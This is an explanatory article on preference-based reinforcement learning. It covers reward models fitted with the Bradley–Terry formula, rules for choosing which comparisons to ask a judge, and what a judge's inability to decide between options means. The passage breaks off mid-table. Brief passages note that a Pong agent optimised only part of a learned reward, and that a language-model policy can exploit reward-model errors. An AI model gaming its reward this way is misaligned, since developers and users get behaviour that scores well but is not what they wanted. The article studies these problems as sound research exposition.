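# Choosing which comparisons to ask about in preference-based reinforcement learning, and avoiding those a judge cannot decide

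## How an agent learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximise the total reward. Somebody must first write a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

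Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written reward with a series of comparisons. A judge looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. The learner infers a reward function from the answers and trains the agent on it. The judge doesn't need to be able to perform the task or score a performance. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But each comparison takes someone time to judge and provides at most one bit of information.

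### The loop

Each cycle of learning begins with the agent acting under its current policy while the learner stores what happens. An untrained agent mostly flails, which gives a judge little basis for comparing two clips. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm called PEBBLE that addresses this with a warm-up. Before anyone compares clips, the agent trains only to visit as wide a variety of states as it can, so the stored behaviour is already diverse when the comparisons start.

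The learner draws segments from this store. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, which a human judge usually sees as a video clip. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Comparing longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, and raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short ones. The team therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which the time raters needed grew in proportion to clip length.

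A query consists of two segments and, normally, the question "which of these two is better?". A store of N segments contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a thousand segments yield 499,500 possible queries. The contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per query. At four seconds each, one person would need about 555 hours to answer them all. Designers therefore set a query budget, which limits the total number of queries. Within that budget, the learner can choose pairs at random or rank them by an estimate of how much it would learn from each.

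The judge then answers. The judge may be a person, an AI model, or a simulated teacher, which is a program that computes its answers from a reward function the learner cannot see. Researchers rely heavily on simulated teachers because testing algorithms on people is slow and because a known reward lets them measure how well the agent ends up doing. AI judges came later. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) trains a simulated robot arm on rankings made by GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that reads images and text. The judge there compares single images rather than clips, but the rest of the cycle is the usual one.

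After each round, the learner fits a reward model to all the judge's answers so far. In most recent work, this model is a neural network. It takes a state and an action and returns a numerical reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much of this reward as possible. As the agent's behaviour changes, it produces new segments, which are added to the store, and the cycle repeats.

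Comparisons need to be collected repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent optimised that part. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Early queries also miss the situations that the policy reaches only after it improves. Refitting the reward model makes previously computed rewards outdated, so PEBBLE recomputes the reward of all stored experience after every update to the model.

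### From answers to a reward

The judge compares whole segments, whereas the agent needs a reward at every step. What connects the two is the return, the sum of the rewards over a segment. Write R(A) and R(B) for the returns that the reward model assigns to segments A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these into the chance that the judge prefers A:

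P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B)

The second form depends only on the difference d. If the two returns are equal, the predicted chance that A wins is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 when the difference is 1 in A's favour, and to 0.95 when it is 3. The Elo system in chess uses the same idea, calculating the odds of a game from the gap between the two players' ratings.

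To fit the reward model, the learner adjusts its parameters until these predicted chances match the answers as well as they can. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For a single query, let y be 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B; then

loss = −( y · log P(A over B) + (1 − y) · log P(B over A) )

and the learner minimises the sum of this over all recorded answers. In plain terms, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the answer the judge actually chose. For the three differences above it works out as follows, with natural logarithms.

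| Return difference in A's favour | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the judge picks A | Loss if the judge picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

An answer that the reward model predicted with high probability adds little to the loss and barely changes the model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in predicted returns has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave to that answer. This is 0.05 when the judge confirms a 0.95 prediction, 0.95 when the judge contradicts it, and 0.5 for either answer when the model gave the pair even odds. Because the return is a sum over steps, the gradient spreads over every state and action in both segments. Identifying which of those steps the judge was responding to takes many overlapping comparisons.

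The formula doesn't determine the reward's zero point or its scale. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The meaning of a given difference in return also depends on how sharply the judge responds to it. Lee and colleagues set this sharpness in their simulated teachers by multiplying the returns by a "rationality constant" β. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the segment with the higher return. When β = 3, a return difference of 1 gives a 0.95 probability of choosing the better segment, which requires a difference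 of 3 when β = 1.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes, somewhat unrealistically, that judges almost never err when the difference in return between two clips is large. People misclick and lose attention on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing the better clip from 0.95 to 0.91 at a difference of 3, and caps it at 0.95 for any difference. When the returns are equal, the model predicts that the judge will choose either clip with probability 0.5. It doesn't allow for a judge who declines to choose, though the interface in the 2017 experiments did let raters give answers that named no winner.

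### From simulated robots to language models

Around 2012, researchers learned rewards from comparisons on small problems, typically by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, later extended this to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. They fitted an ensemble of reward models, three by default, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded answers. They trained the agent on the models' average reward and used the disagreement among the models as a rough guide to which pairs to ask about.

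On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 queries came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as a simulated teacher's, except on one task, where they did clearly better. This comparison is loose because the human results come from a single run per task, while the simulated teacher's are averaged over five. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which it had no reward function, with 900 queries in under an hour. Overall, the judges saw less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

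Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human queries each. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers. The paper's tentative explanation is that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. If that is right, some of the queries asked for comparisons that the raters could not judge well.

Developers train language models in the same way, except that people compare whole answers instead of segments. In the pipeline Liu and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune a model on written demonstrations. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a policy that does so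 can exploit the reward model's errors. The shared prompt makes the comparison cleaner than in robotics, where the two segments generally begin in different situations and the judge has to allow for that.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, DPO replaces the return of an answer with a multiple of log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability that the policy being trained gives the answer and *q* is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. Minimising the same cross-entropy loss then fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reinforcement learning stage.

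Comparisons are now one of several ingredients in language-model training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with DPO before a final stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, meaning tasks whose results a program can check. DPO gave that final stage a better starting point than fine-tuning alone. However, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training entirely for checkable reasoning and agent tasks. Comparisons matter most for tasks where the results can't be checked this way and someone has to judge them.

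### Questions a judge cannot answer

An answer the learner could have predicted barely changes the reward model, as the table shows, so a learner that can ask for only a limited number of comparisons has reason to choose the pairs it is least sure of. But a predicted chance near 0.5 can have two causes. The learner may not yet know which segment is better, or the two may be about equally good, in which case the judge may not know either.

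*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a household robot that has to learn how fast its user would like it to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot initially considers all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely. If it looks for the question that eliminates the most wrong hypotheses, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. Suppose that every user has a favourite speed and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Then users with a favourite below 5 m/s should choose 4.9 and the others 5.1, so a correct answer rules out half the range. But the user cannot tell the two movements apart and has to guess, so a robot that trusts the answer discards a randomly chosen half of the range.

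If the robot had asked the same question many times, the guesses would have split evenly and the reward model would have correctly learned a difference close to zero. That would be a poor use of a few hundred queries, and the robot still wouldn't know which half of the range contains the user's favourite.

In this example, a robot that can stage any movement could instead ask users to choose between 2 and 8 m/s. That pair has the same midpoint, so under the same assumption about users it separates the same two halves, and hardly anyone would have trouble seeing the difference. A learner that draws its queries from what the agent has already done has fewer pairs to choose from. Once a policy behaves consistently, its segments tend to resemble one another, and when two segments do differ widely, the reward model may well predict the answer already.

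## What makes a comparison informative

A learner scores every candidate pair with a selection rule and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the judge. Most rules need several guesses at the reward, so the learner keeps a set of reward hypotheses that fit the answers so far. It gets these by sampling from a probability distribution over rewards or by training an ensemble of reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each hypothesis gives a probability p that the first option wins, and p̄ is the average of p over the hypotheses.

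Two of the scores below use entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a two-way outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p = 0.5, 0.29 bits when p = 0.95, and zero when the outcome is certain.

### Five rules and three queries

Suppose the learner considers two reward hypotheses equally likely. For query A, both predict that the judge is equally likely to choose either option. For query B, one predicts a 95% chance that the judge will choose the first option, and the other predicts 5%. For query C, both predict 95%. Only the answer to B can help the learner decide between the hypotheses.

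| Rule | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | none; every pair has the same chance | – | – | – |
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Ensemble disagreement | average of (p − p̄)² | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Volume removal | 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Information gain | H(p̄) − average of H(p) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Uniform sampling draws pairs at random from the stored segments. It adds no computation and is the usual baseline, but it does not favor B over A or C when choosing queries.

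Predictive entropy picks the pairs whose answer the learner finds hardest to predict. Lee and colleagues compute it from a single reward model, while others average the predictions of several models first. In both versions the score depends only on the predicted probability that one option is preferred, which is 0.5 for both A and B. The rule therefore avoids C but gives A and B the same score, even though an answer to one would resolve the learner's uncertainty and an answer to the other would not reduce it.

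Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions. It is zero for A and C, where the two hypotheses predict the same thing, and 0.45² ≈ 0.20 for B. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes it as the variance of the predicted winner rather than of the predicted chance. Taken literally, that version gives the maximum score to a pair for which one model predicts 0.51 and another 0.49, even though such a pair is almost the same as query A. *APReL* (2021), a software library for preference-based learning, uses "disagreement" for a different rule, which looks for two reward hypotheses that are both likely and far apart, then shows the judge the behaviour that would be best under each.

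Information gain is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward. For B, the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Either answer shifts the odds to 95/5 in favour of one hypothesis, which leaves 0.29 bits, so the query yields 0.71 bits. For A, the odds stay at 50/50 whatever the judge says, so the query yields 0 bits.

Disagreement and information gain rank these three queries in the same order, but they can rank others differently. Predictions of 0.40 and 0.60 have a variance of 0.01, as do predictions of 0.79 and 0.99. The first pair yields about 0.03 bits and the second about 0.09, because a hypothesis that gives an outcome only a 1% chance loses most of its credibility if that outcome occurs. For a given amount of disagreement, information gain is therefore higher for questions whose answer is fairly predictable under the hypotheses.

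### How volume removal comes to favour identical options

Volume removal began as an attempt to eliminate wrong hypotheses as fast as possible. If judges never erred, each answer would rule out some hypotheses, and the best query would be the one expected to rule out the most. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) explains that because judges do err, the learner can only adjust the weight of each hypothesis, and it measures a query by how much weight the answer is expected to remove. After each answer, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. The weights then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed.

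Two hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5 each. An answer to query A removes half of each weight, while an answer to query B removes 95% of one and 5% of the other. Both answers remove half the total weight. But once the learner rescales the weights to add up to 1, the two hypotheses in A are back at 0.5 each. The rule scores a query before that rescaling, so it counts the weight removed in A even though the final weights are unchanged.

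Bıyık and colleagues proved that this flaw goes all the way up to the optimum. Let a query show K options. The average predicted probabilities of the K answers add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and the volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K. If the K options are the same behaviour shown K times, every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of exactly 1/K, and the query reaches the maximum. A question that cannot teach anything is therefore a global optimum of the rule. (The printed proof squares each hypothesis's probability before averaging, whereas the formula the team computes averages first. The theorem holds either way, but only the second order of operations makes A and B tie.)

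A learner that uses volume removal still rarely asks about two identical clips, because finding the best pair is a hard optimisation problem with many local optima, and search algorithms usually stop at one of those. Bıyık and colleagues remark that the method works in practice because of this difficulty. But the local optima can be poor questions, and *APReL* notes that volume removal often produces queries that compare very similar trajectories.

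With two options, the volume removed equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the averaged prediction. Both this quantity and the entropy H(p̄) increase as p̄ approaches 1/2, so they rank pairs in the same order. The result Bıyık and colleagues proved about identical options therefore also applies to predictive entropy.

### Subtracting the judge's own uncertainty

The formula for information gain in the table subtracts the average of H(p) from H(p̄). H(p̄) is the learner's uncertainty about what the judge will answer. The average of H(p) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the reward, since a judge with known tastes may still be torn between the options. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that an answer can resolve. A query therefore scores well if the learner cannot predict the answer but the judge would answer confidently under each hypothesis about the reward.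 Bıyık and colleagues point out that this favours easy questions without an extra term for ease.

The household robot learning its user's favourite speed shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose the reward of a movement falls by 1 for every metre per second between its speed and the favourite, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s and the choice between 2 and 8 m/s both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit, but the first yields about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.76. The first yields so little because even for a user who strongly likes slow movements, the reward at 4.9 m/s is only 0.2 higher than at 5.1, so the user picks 4.9 just 55% of the time.

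That difference comes entirely from assuming that answers to close comparisons are unreliable. If the learner instead assumes that the user always picks the closer speed, however small the gap, the second term is zero for every query. Information gain then equals predictive entropy, and asking about 2 and 8 is no more informative than asking about 4.9 and 5.1.

To compute information gain, the learner samples reward hypotheses, calculates p for each and puts the values into the formula. This takes about as much computation as volume removal. Planning the best sequence of queries is intractable in general, so the learner picks the best next query each time. Bıyık and colleagues prove a limit on how many extra queries this requires, provided the pool of queries is finite and sampling error is negligible. To collect at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence,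 the learner needs at most log(1/ε) times as many queries. For 95% of the information, that is at most about three times as many.

### Testing information gain on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four environments: an abstract linear system, a driving simulation, a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. In each, the reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features, such as speed and distance to the nearest car. The learner picked its queries from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. For each environment, they simulated 100 users with random weights and tracked how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction.

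The learner learned faster with information gain in all four environments, whether or not the simulated users could also answer "about equal". Information gain led to clearly fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early queries, when mistakes mislead the learner most, but only slightly fewer than pairs drawn at random. Much of the difference from volume removal therefore comes from how hard volume removal's questions are. The simulated users also answered according to the same choice model that the learner used to calculate information gain, an advantage the rule wouldn't have with people.

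The user study removed this advantage. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 worked with the Fetch robot. They first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen which question. They could not answer "About equal". After every question, they rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

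Participants rated the information gain questions as easier than the volume removal questions in all three environments (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that participants said they could not tell apart, which information gain largely avoided. This difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch robot. After the driving and tossing tasks, each participant also compared two trajectories, one optimised for the reward learned from each rule's questions. Participants preferred the one based on information gain (p < 0.05 in both tasks). The team skipped this test on the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

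*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer paper from an overlapping team, reports the same comparison in the same environments, so it adds little independent evidence. The study is small, but its result on how easy the questions were to answer is consistent across tasks and matches the formula's prediction. It compared information gain only with volume removal, so it doesn't show that people find information gain questions easier than those chosen by ensemble disagreement. Ensemble disagreement is the more common rule for neural network reward models, and it also gives identical pairs a score of zero.

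### Close calls between very different options

Another way to measure what a comparison teaches comes from classical statistics. Suppose the reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features, and let Δφ be the list of differences between the two options' features. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of one comparison, which measures how precisely the answer pins down the weights:

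I = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

The first factor, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. If the learner used only this factor, it would always choose the comparison with p closest to 0.5. The second factor is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a square table that holds the product of every two entries in the difference. Because of this second factor, a comparison with p further from 0.5 can be more informative.

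A robot's reward might depend on its speed and its clearance from obstacles, with the learner currently estimating both weights at 1. In one query, the first option is 0.1 units faster than the second and has 0.1 units less clearance. In another, both differences are 3 units. The learner predicts 50/50 for both queries, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 in each. But the entries in the outer product of the feature differences have a size of 0.01 in the first query and 9 in the second, so the second query is 900 times as informative.

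If the user's true weights are 1.5 for speed and 0.5 for clearance, the returns in the second query differ by 3 and the user picks the faster option 95% of the time. In the first query the returns differ by 0.1, and the user picks the faster option 52% of the time. The learner is equally unsure about both queries, but the user finds only the first one hard. If the two weights are equal, the user finds the second query hard too. An even split of answers to it would still show that the user trades speed against clearance at about one to one, whereas an even split on the first query would be compatible with almost any weights. If the options are identical, Δφ and the Fisher information are both zero, however unsure the learner and the user are.

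A comparison with a clear answer can be the most informative. If the learner estimates a single feature's weight at 1, the Fisher information about that weight is 0.0025 when the options differ by 0.1 in the feature and 0.20 when they differ by 1. It peaks at 0.44, at a difference of 2.4, where the user picks the better option about 92% of the time, and falls to 0.17 at a difference of 5. Information is low for very similar options because the weight barely affects the choice, and it falls for very different ones because the answer is almost certain in advance.

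These figures hold only near the learner's current estimate of the weights. If the estimate is badly wrong, so is p, and a query that looks evenly balanced may have an obvious answer. Liu and colleagues add that the formula is only a local approximation for deep reward models, and that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate it is.

### Choosing several queries at once

One comparison gives information about one combination of weights. In the robot example, the second query measures how speed trades off against clearance, but not the sum of their weights. A learner that asks many queries before it refits the reward model can therefore waste most of them if the highest-scoring pairs are all similar. D-optimal designs address this by adding up the Fisher information of a whole batch and choosing the batch whose sum has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if any combination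 of weights goes unmeasured. Coverage-based sampling is a cruder remedy that needs no reward model. Lee and colleagues join the states of both segments of a pair into one long vector, then pick queries so that no candidate pair lies far from its nearest chosen one. This spreads the queries out but does not account for whether the answers are already predictable. Hybrid rules first shortlist the pairs with the highest disagreement or entropy, then choose a varied subset of them.

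Two papers object that these rules seek an accurate reward everywhere, which a learner doesn't need. *OPRIDE* (2026), which deals with learning from a fixed dataset, argues that disagreement and information gain can lead to queries about situations that the best policy would never enter. It instead chooses queries for what they reveal about the best policy, by reducing uncertainty about how much reward the agent can collect from each state. *UBP2* (2026) adds that existing methods usually score only a small random batch of candidates, so they can miss the best comparison available. It ranks pairs across all stored experience, using a score that combines uncertainty about the reward with how likely the options are to be good. Under either approach, a pair of equally hopeless behaviours gets lower priority, even if the reward models disagree about it.

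### Estimating uncertainty in deep reward models

Disagreement and information gain are only as good as the set of hypotheses used to compute them. When the reward has only a handful of feature weights, the learner can draw a hundred samples from the distribution over rewards, as Bıyık and colleagues did. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and sampling from a distribution over all of them takes a lot of computation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses two common substitutes. One is an ensemble, and the other is dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to obtain varied predictions. Ensembles are usually small because each member must be trained separately. Lee and colleagues used three models, so they computed each variance from three numbers.

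Zhou and Biyik propose PreferenceEKF, which yields as many samples as the learner wants from a single network. It relies on the observation that large networks have far more parameters than they need, so a much smaller number of directions can capture most of the useful variation. The method first trains the reward model on eight answered queries and records the parameters as they change. It then extracts 200 directions from this record using singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation in a dataset. After that, the parameters can change only along these directions, so 200 numbers are enough to describe them.

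The learner now represents its knowledge of the reward as a Gaussian distribution over 200 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. In the full network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units, the weights between those two layers alone would need a covariance matrix with more than 16 million entries. To choose a query, the learner samples 100 points from the Gaussian and converts each into a complete reward model. It uses the 100 models' predictions to compute the information gain of each candidate pair, then asks the judge about the pair with the highest gain.

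An extended Kalman filter then updates the distribution. Kalman filters track a hidden quantity, such as the position of an aircraft, through a series of noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the reward model's position, and each answer from the judge is a measurement. The filter replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight line near the current mean. It then shifts the mean in proportion to the gap between the predicted answer and the actual one, and narrows the distribution. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all previous answers to avoid forgetting them.

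The strength of the filter's response to an answer depends on p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two returns, which replaces the feature difference used in the linear case. Zhou and Biyik emphasise that the first factor makes updates strongest when the model predicts a tie. But if the two segments are nearly identical, the gradients almost cancel and the answer barely changes the model.

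In tests with 60 queries on each of 12 simulated control tasks, PreferenceEKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models and better predicted the answers to unseen comparisons. Its advantage seems to come more from how it learns from answers than from which queries it chooses, since choosing them by information gain was not significantly better than choosing them at random (p = 0.077). The method uses a Gaussian, which has only one peak, so it suits a single judge better than a group with conflicting preferences.

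### Pairs that split the models but not the judge

Unlike volume removal, ensemble disagreement does not favor comparisons between identical segments. Every reward model in the ensemble gives identical segments equal returns and predicts a preference probability of 0.5, so the variance across models is zero. The variance is also close to zero for very similar segments, as long as small changes in a segment cause only small changes in the models' predictions.

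Disagreement only compares the models with one another, so it can still pick pairs that a judge cannot separate. Suppose one model puts the first segment ahead by 3 and another puts it behind by 3, while the true returns are equal. To the learner this looks like query B, with a disagreement of 0.20, but to the judge it is query A. Models trained on few answers can easily diverge like this on unfamiliar behaviour. Their predictions may also depend on exact joint angles and velocities that a person watching a short clip wouldn't notice.

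Lee and colleagues measured how often different sampling rules choose near-ties, using a simulated teacher that answers "equal" when the true returns are close. On a four-legged walking task with 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling drew a larger share of "equal" answers than the other rules, although the agents trained with them performed better. The teacher could report a tie, but a judge who had to name a winner would have guessed.

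Information gain has the same weakness. Its term for the judge's uncertainty is an average over the learner's hypotheses, so if none of them predicts a close call, the term stays small however hard the judge finds the question. Information gain also depends on an assumption about how sensitive the judge is to differences in return. In query B, each hypothesis puts one option ahead by 3. If the judge is only a tenth as sensitive as assumed, the better option wins 57% of the time instead of 95%, and the query yields 0.02 bits rather than 0.71. The learner still updates using the assumed sensitivity, so a single answer shifts its odds to 95/5, and 43% of the time the shift favours the wrong hypothesis.

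Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the judge. They suggest learning the model for each user, and their appendix describes how to include unknown parameters, such as the judge's sharpness, in the calculation. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people respond to the whole reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead has the robot decide, before each query, which features the person is likely to attend to and adjust the predicted answer accordingly. The robot then uses information gain to favour pairs that differ in the features it still needs to learn about. This helps if people do attend to those features, which is again an assumption about the judge.

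## What a judge may mean by "cannot decide"

Methods based on ensemble disagreement or information gain can only estimate which pairs a judge will find hard. A judge who is free to decline a question provides that information directly. But people decline for different reasons, some of which imply that the two options have about the same return and some of which imply nothing about the returns.

### Five situations behind one answer

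In the simplest case, a judge cannot decide because the two clips look the same. For example, a four-legged robot might walk at 1.00 m/s in one clip and 1.02 m/s in the other, a difference too small to notice. The reward may still differ in ways a video doesn't show. Standard simulated robotics tasks, for instance, penalise large motor torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

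A judge can also see a large difference between two clips and still prefer neither. Suppose the robot should carry its body 45 cm above the ground. In one clip it crouches at 37 cm, and in the other it stands at 53 cm. The clips are easy to tell apart, but both robots are 8 cm off. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for teaching four-legged robots from comparisons, explicitly distinguishes two reasons a judge may struggle. The judge may be unable to tell the trajectories (the recorded behaviours) apart, or may be able to tell them apart but have no preference between them. In the second case the returns are equal, so the learner can infer that standing too tall is as bad as crouching too low.

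If the robot falls over in both clips, the judge may feel that neither deserves a vote. This answer reflects that both returns are low. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent it, because the model's predictions depend only on the difference between the returns. One failure may still be better than the other, for example if the robot took two steps before falling. The learner needs such differences early in training, when almost every clip is a failure.

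In other pairs, each option is better on a different criterion. For example, one answer to a medical question may be complete but hard to follow, while the other is clear but leaves out a side effect. The judge may know exactly what is good and bad about each answer and still have no common scale for weighing clarity against completeness. Philosophers call such items incommensurable, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*).

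The returns in such a pair can be far apart. In the earlier choice between a robot that is 3 units faster and one that keeps 3 units more clearance from obstacles, the faster robot can have a much higher return if speed has more weight and a much lower one if clearance does. A judge who finds both weightings reasonable can't choose. If the learner records a tie, it will infer that the two weights are equal, which the judge never claimed.

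Finally, the judge may lack the knowledge or attention to tell which option is better. Someone without medical training can't say which of two recommended doses is safe, and a tired rater may have looked away during a clip. Such an answer depends on the judge or on how the clip was filmed, so it gives no information about the reward, and the true difference could be very large.

Even a sincere answer of "equally good" may not mean that two segments have equal returns, because judges may be comparing something else. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people respond to regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best the agent could have done from its starting point. Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. Two steps towards the destination and two steps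 away from it both have a return of −2. The first segment has a regret of 0, but the second has a regret of 4, because the van now needs 14 steps in all instead of ten. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the first.

The opposite mismatch, equal regret but different returns, is more of a problem for a learner that takes "equally good" to mean equal return. In the team's delivery task, a step on brick costs 2 and a step on white road costs 1. If one van follows its best route over brick and another follows its best route over white road, both have zero regret, and a judge who compares regret will call them equally good. That learner would then conclude that brick costs no more than white road. Across 1,812 answers from 50 people, regret predicted the choices better than return did, with a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. The gap is modest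 and comes from a single task, whose rules the team had taught the participants beforehand.

### The small-improvement test

When a judge cannot decide between A and B, two more queries can check whether they are exactly equal. In the first, the judge confirms that A+, a slightly better version of A, beats A. In the second, the judge compares A+ with B. If R(A) = R(B) and R(A+) > R(A), then R(A+) > R(B), so the judge should choose A+. If the judge still cannot decide, A and B were not exactly equal.

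*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the philosopher Joseph Raz applied the test to a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version of the argument, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

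A judge should rate the robots at 37 and 53 cm as equal, since both are 8 cm from the target height. If the crouching robot is raised to 39 cm, it is only 6 cm off, so a judge who can see the change should prefer it. In the medical example, correcting a spelling mistake improves the complete answer, but the judge still cannot decide whether it is better than the clear one, so it was wrong to record the original comparison as a tie.

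The test cannot show why the two were unequal. A judge who knows nothing about doses will be just as unable to decide after the spelling correction, and a robot that staggers half a step further before falling may still not deserve to be preferred.

### Luce's cups of coffee

The simplest explanation for a persistent "cannot decide" is that the differences were too small to notice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected to the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, which means that anyone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. His counterexample is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose there are 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so is indifferent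 between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

If "cannot tell apart" meant "equal", the 400 equalities would together make the first and last cups equal. Luce's alternative is a semiorder. In its simplest form, every option has a value, and the judge prefers one option to another when its value is higher by at least some threshold t. Otherwise the judge is indifferent. Preference is transitive under this rule, but indifference isn't. An undecided answer means only that the two values differ by less than t, so all 400 such answers are compatible with a clear preference for the first cup.

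A semiorder can also produce the result of the small-improvement test. Suppose the threshold t is 1, and A, B and A+ have values of 0, 0.5 and 1.2. The judge notices that A+ is better than A, but cannot separate B from either of them. All three are still comparable, because B is better than A and worse than A+, but by less than the judge can notice.

A fixed threshold cannot explain every case of indecision, though. Suppose we improve A twice, each time by enough for the judge to notice, and call the result A++. A++ is then worth at least 2t more than A, so B cannot be within t of both A and A++. A judge who still can't decide between A++ and B is therefore not applying one threshold to one scale of value. This could easily happen with the medical answers. The judge may agree that correcting the spelling and then rewriting a muddled paragraph each improved the answer, and still not know how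 to weigh the result against a clearer answer that omits a side effect.

Defenders of the threshold reading can reply that people detect small differences more easily between similar options, so the threshold is larger for A against B than for A against A+. That is plausible, but it means a threshold measured on similar clips won't apply to dissimilar ones. A single round of the test is also weak evidence, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

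Thresholds can also cause problems when the rater does name a winner. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare clips of a one-legged robot called Hopper. Raters were to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right or, if the two were "roughly tied", the one in which its body was higher. Suppose a rater treats distances within 15 cm of each other as roughly tied.

| Clip | Distance moved | Body height |
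|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | highest |
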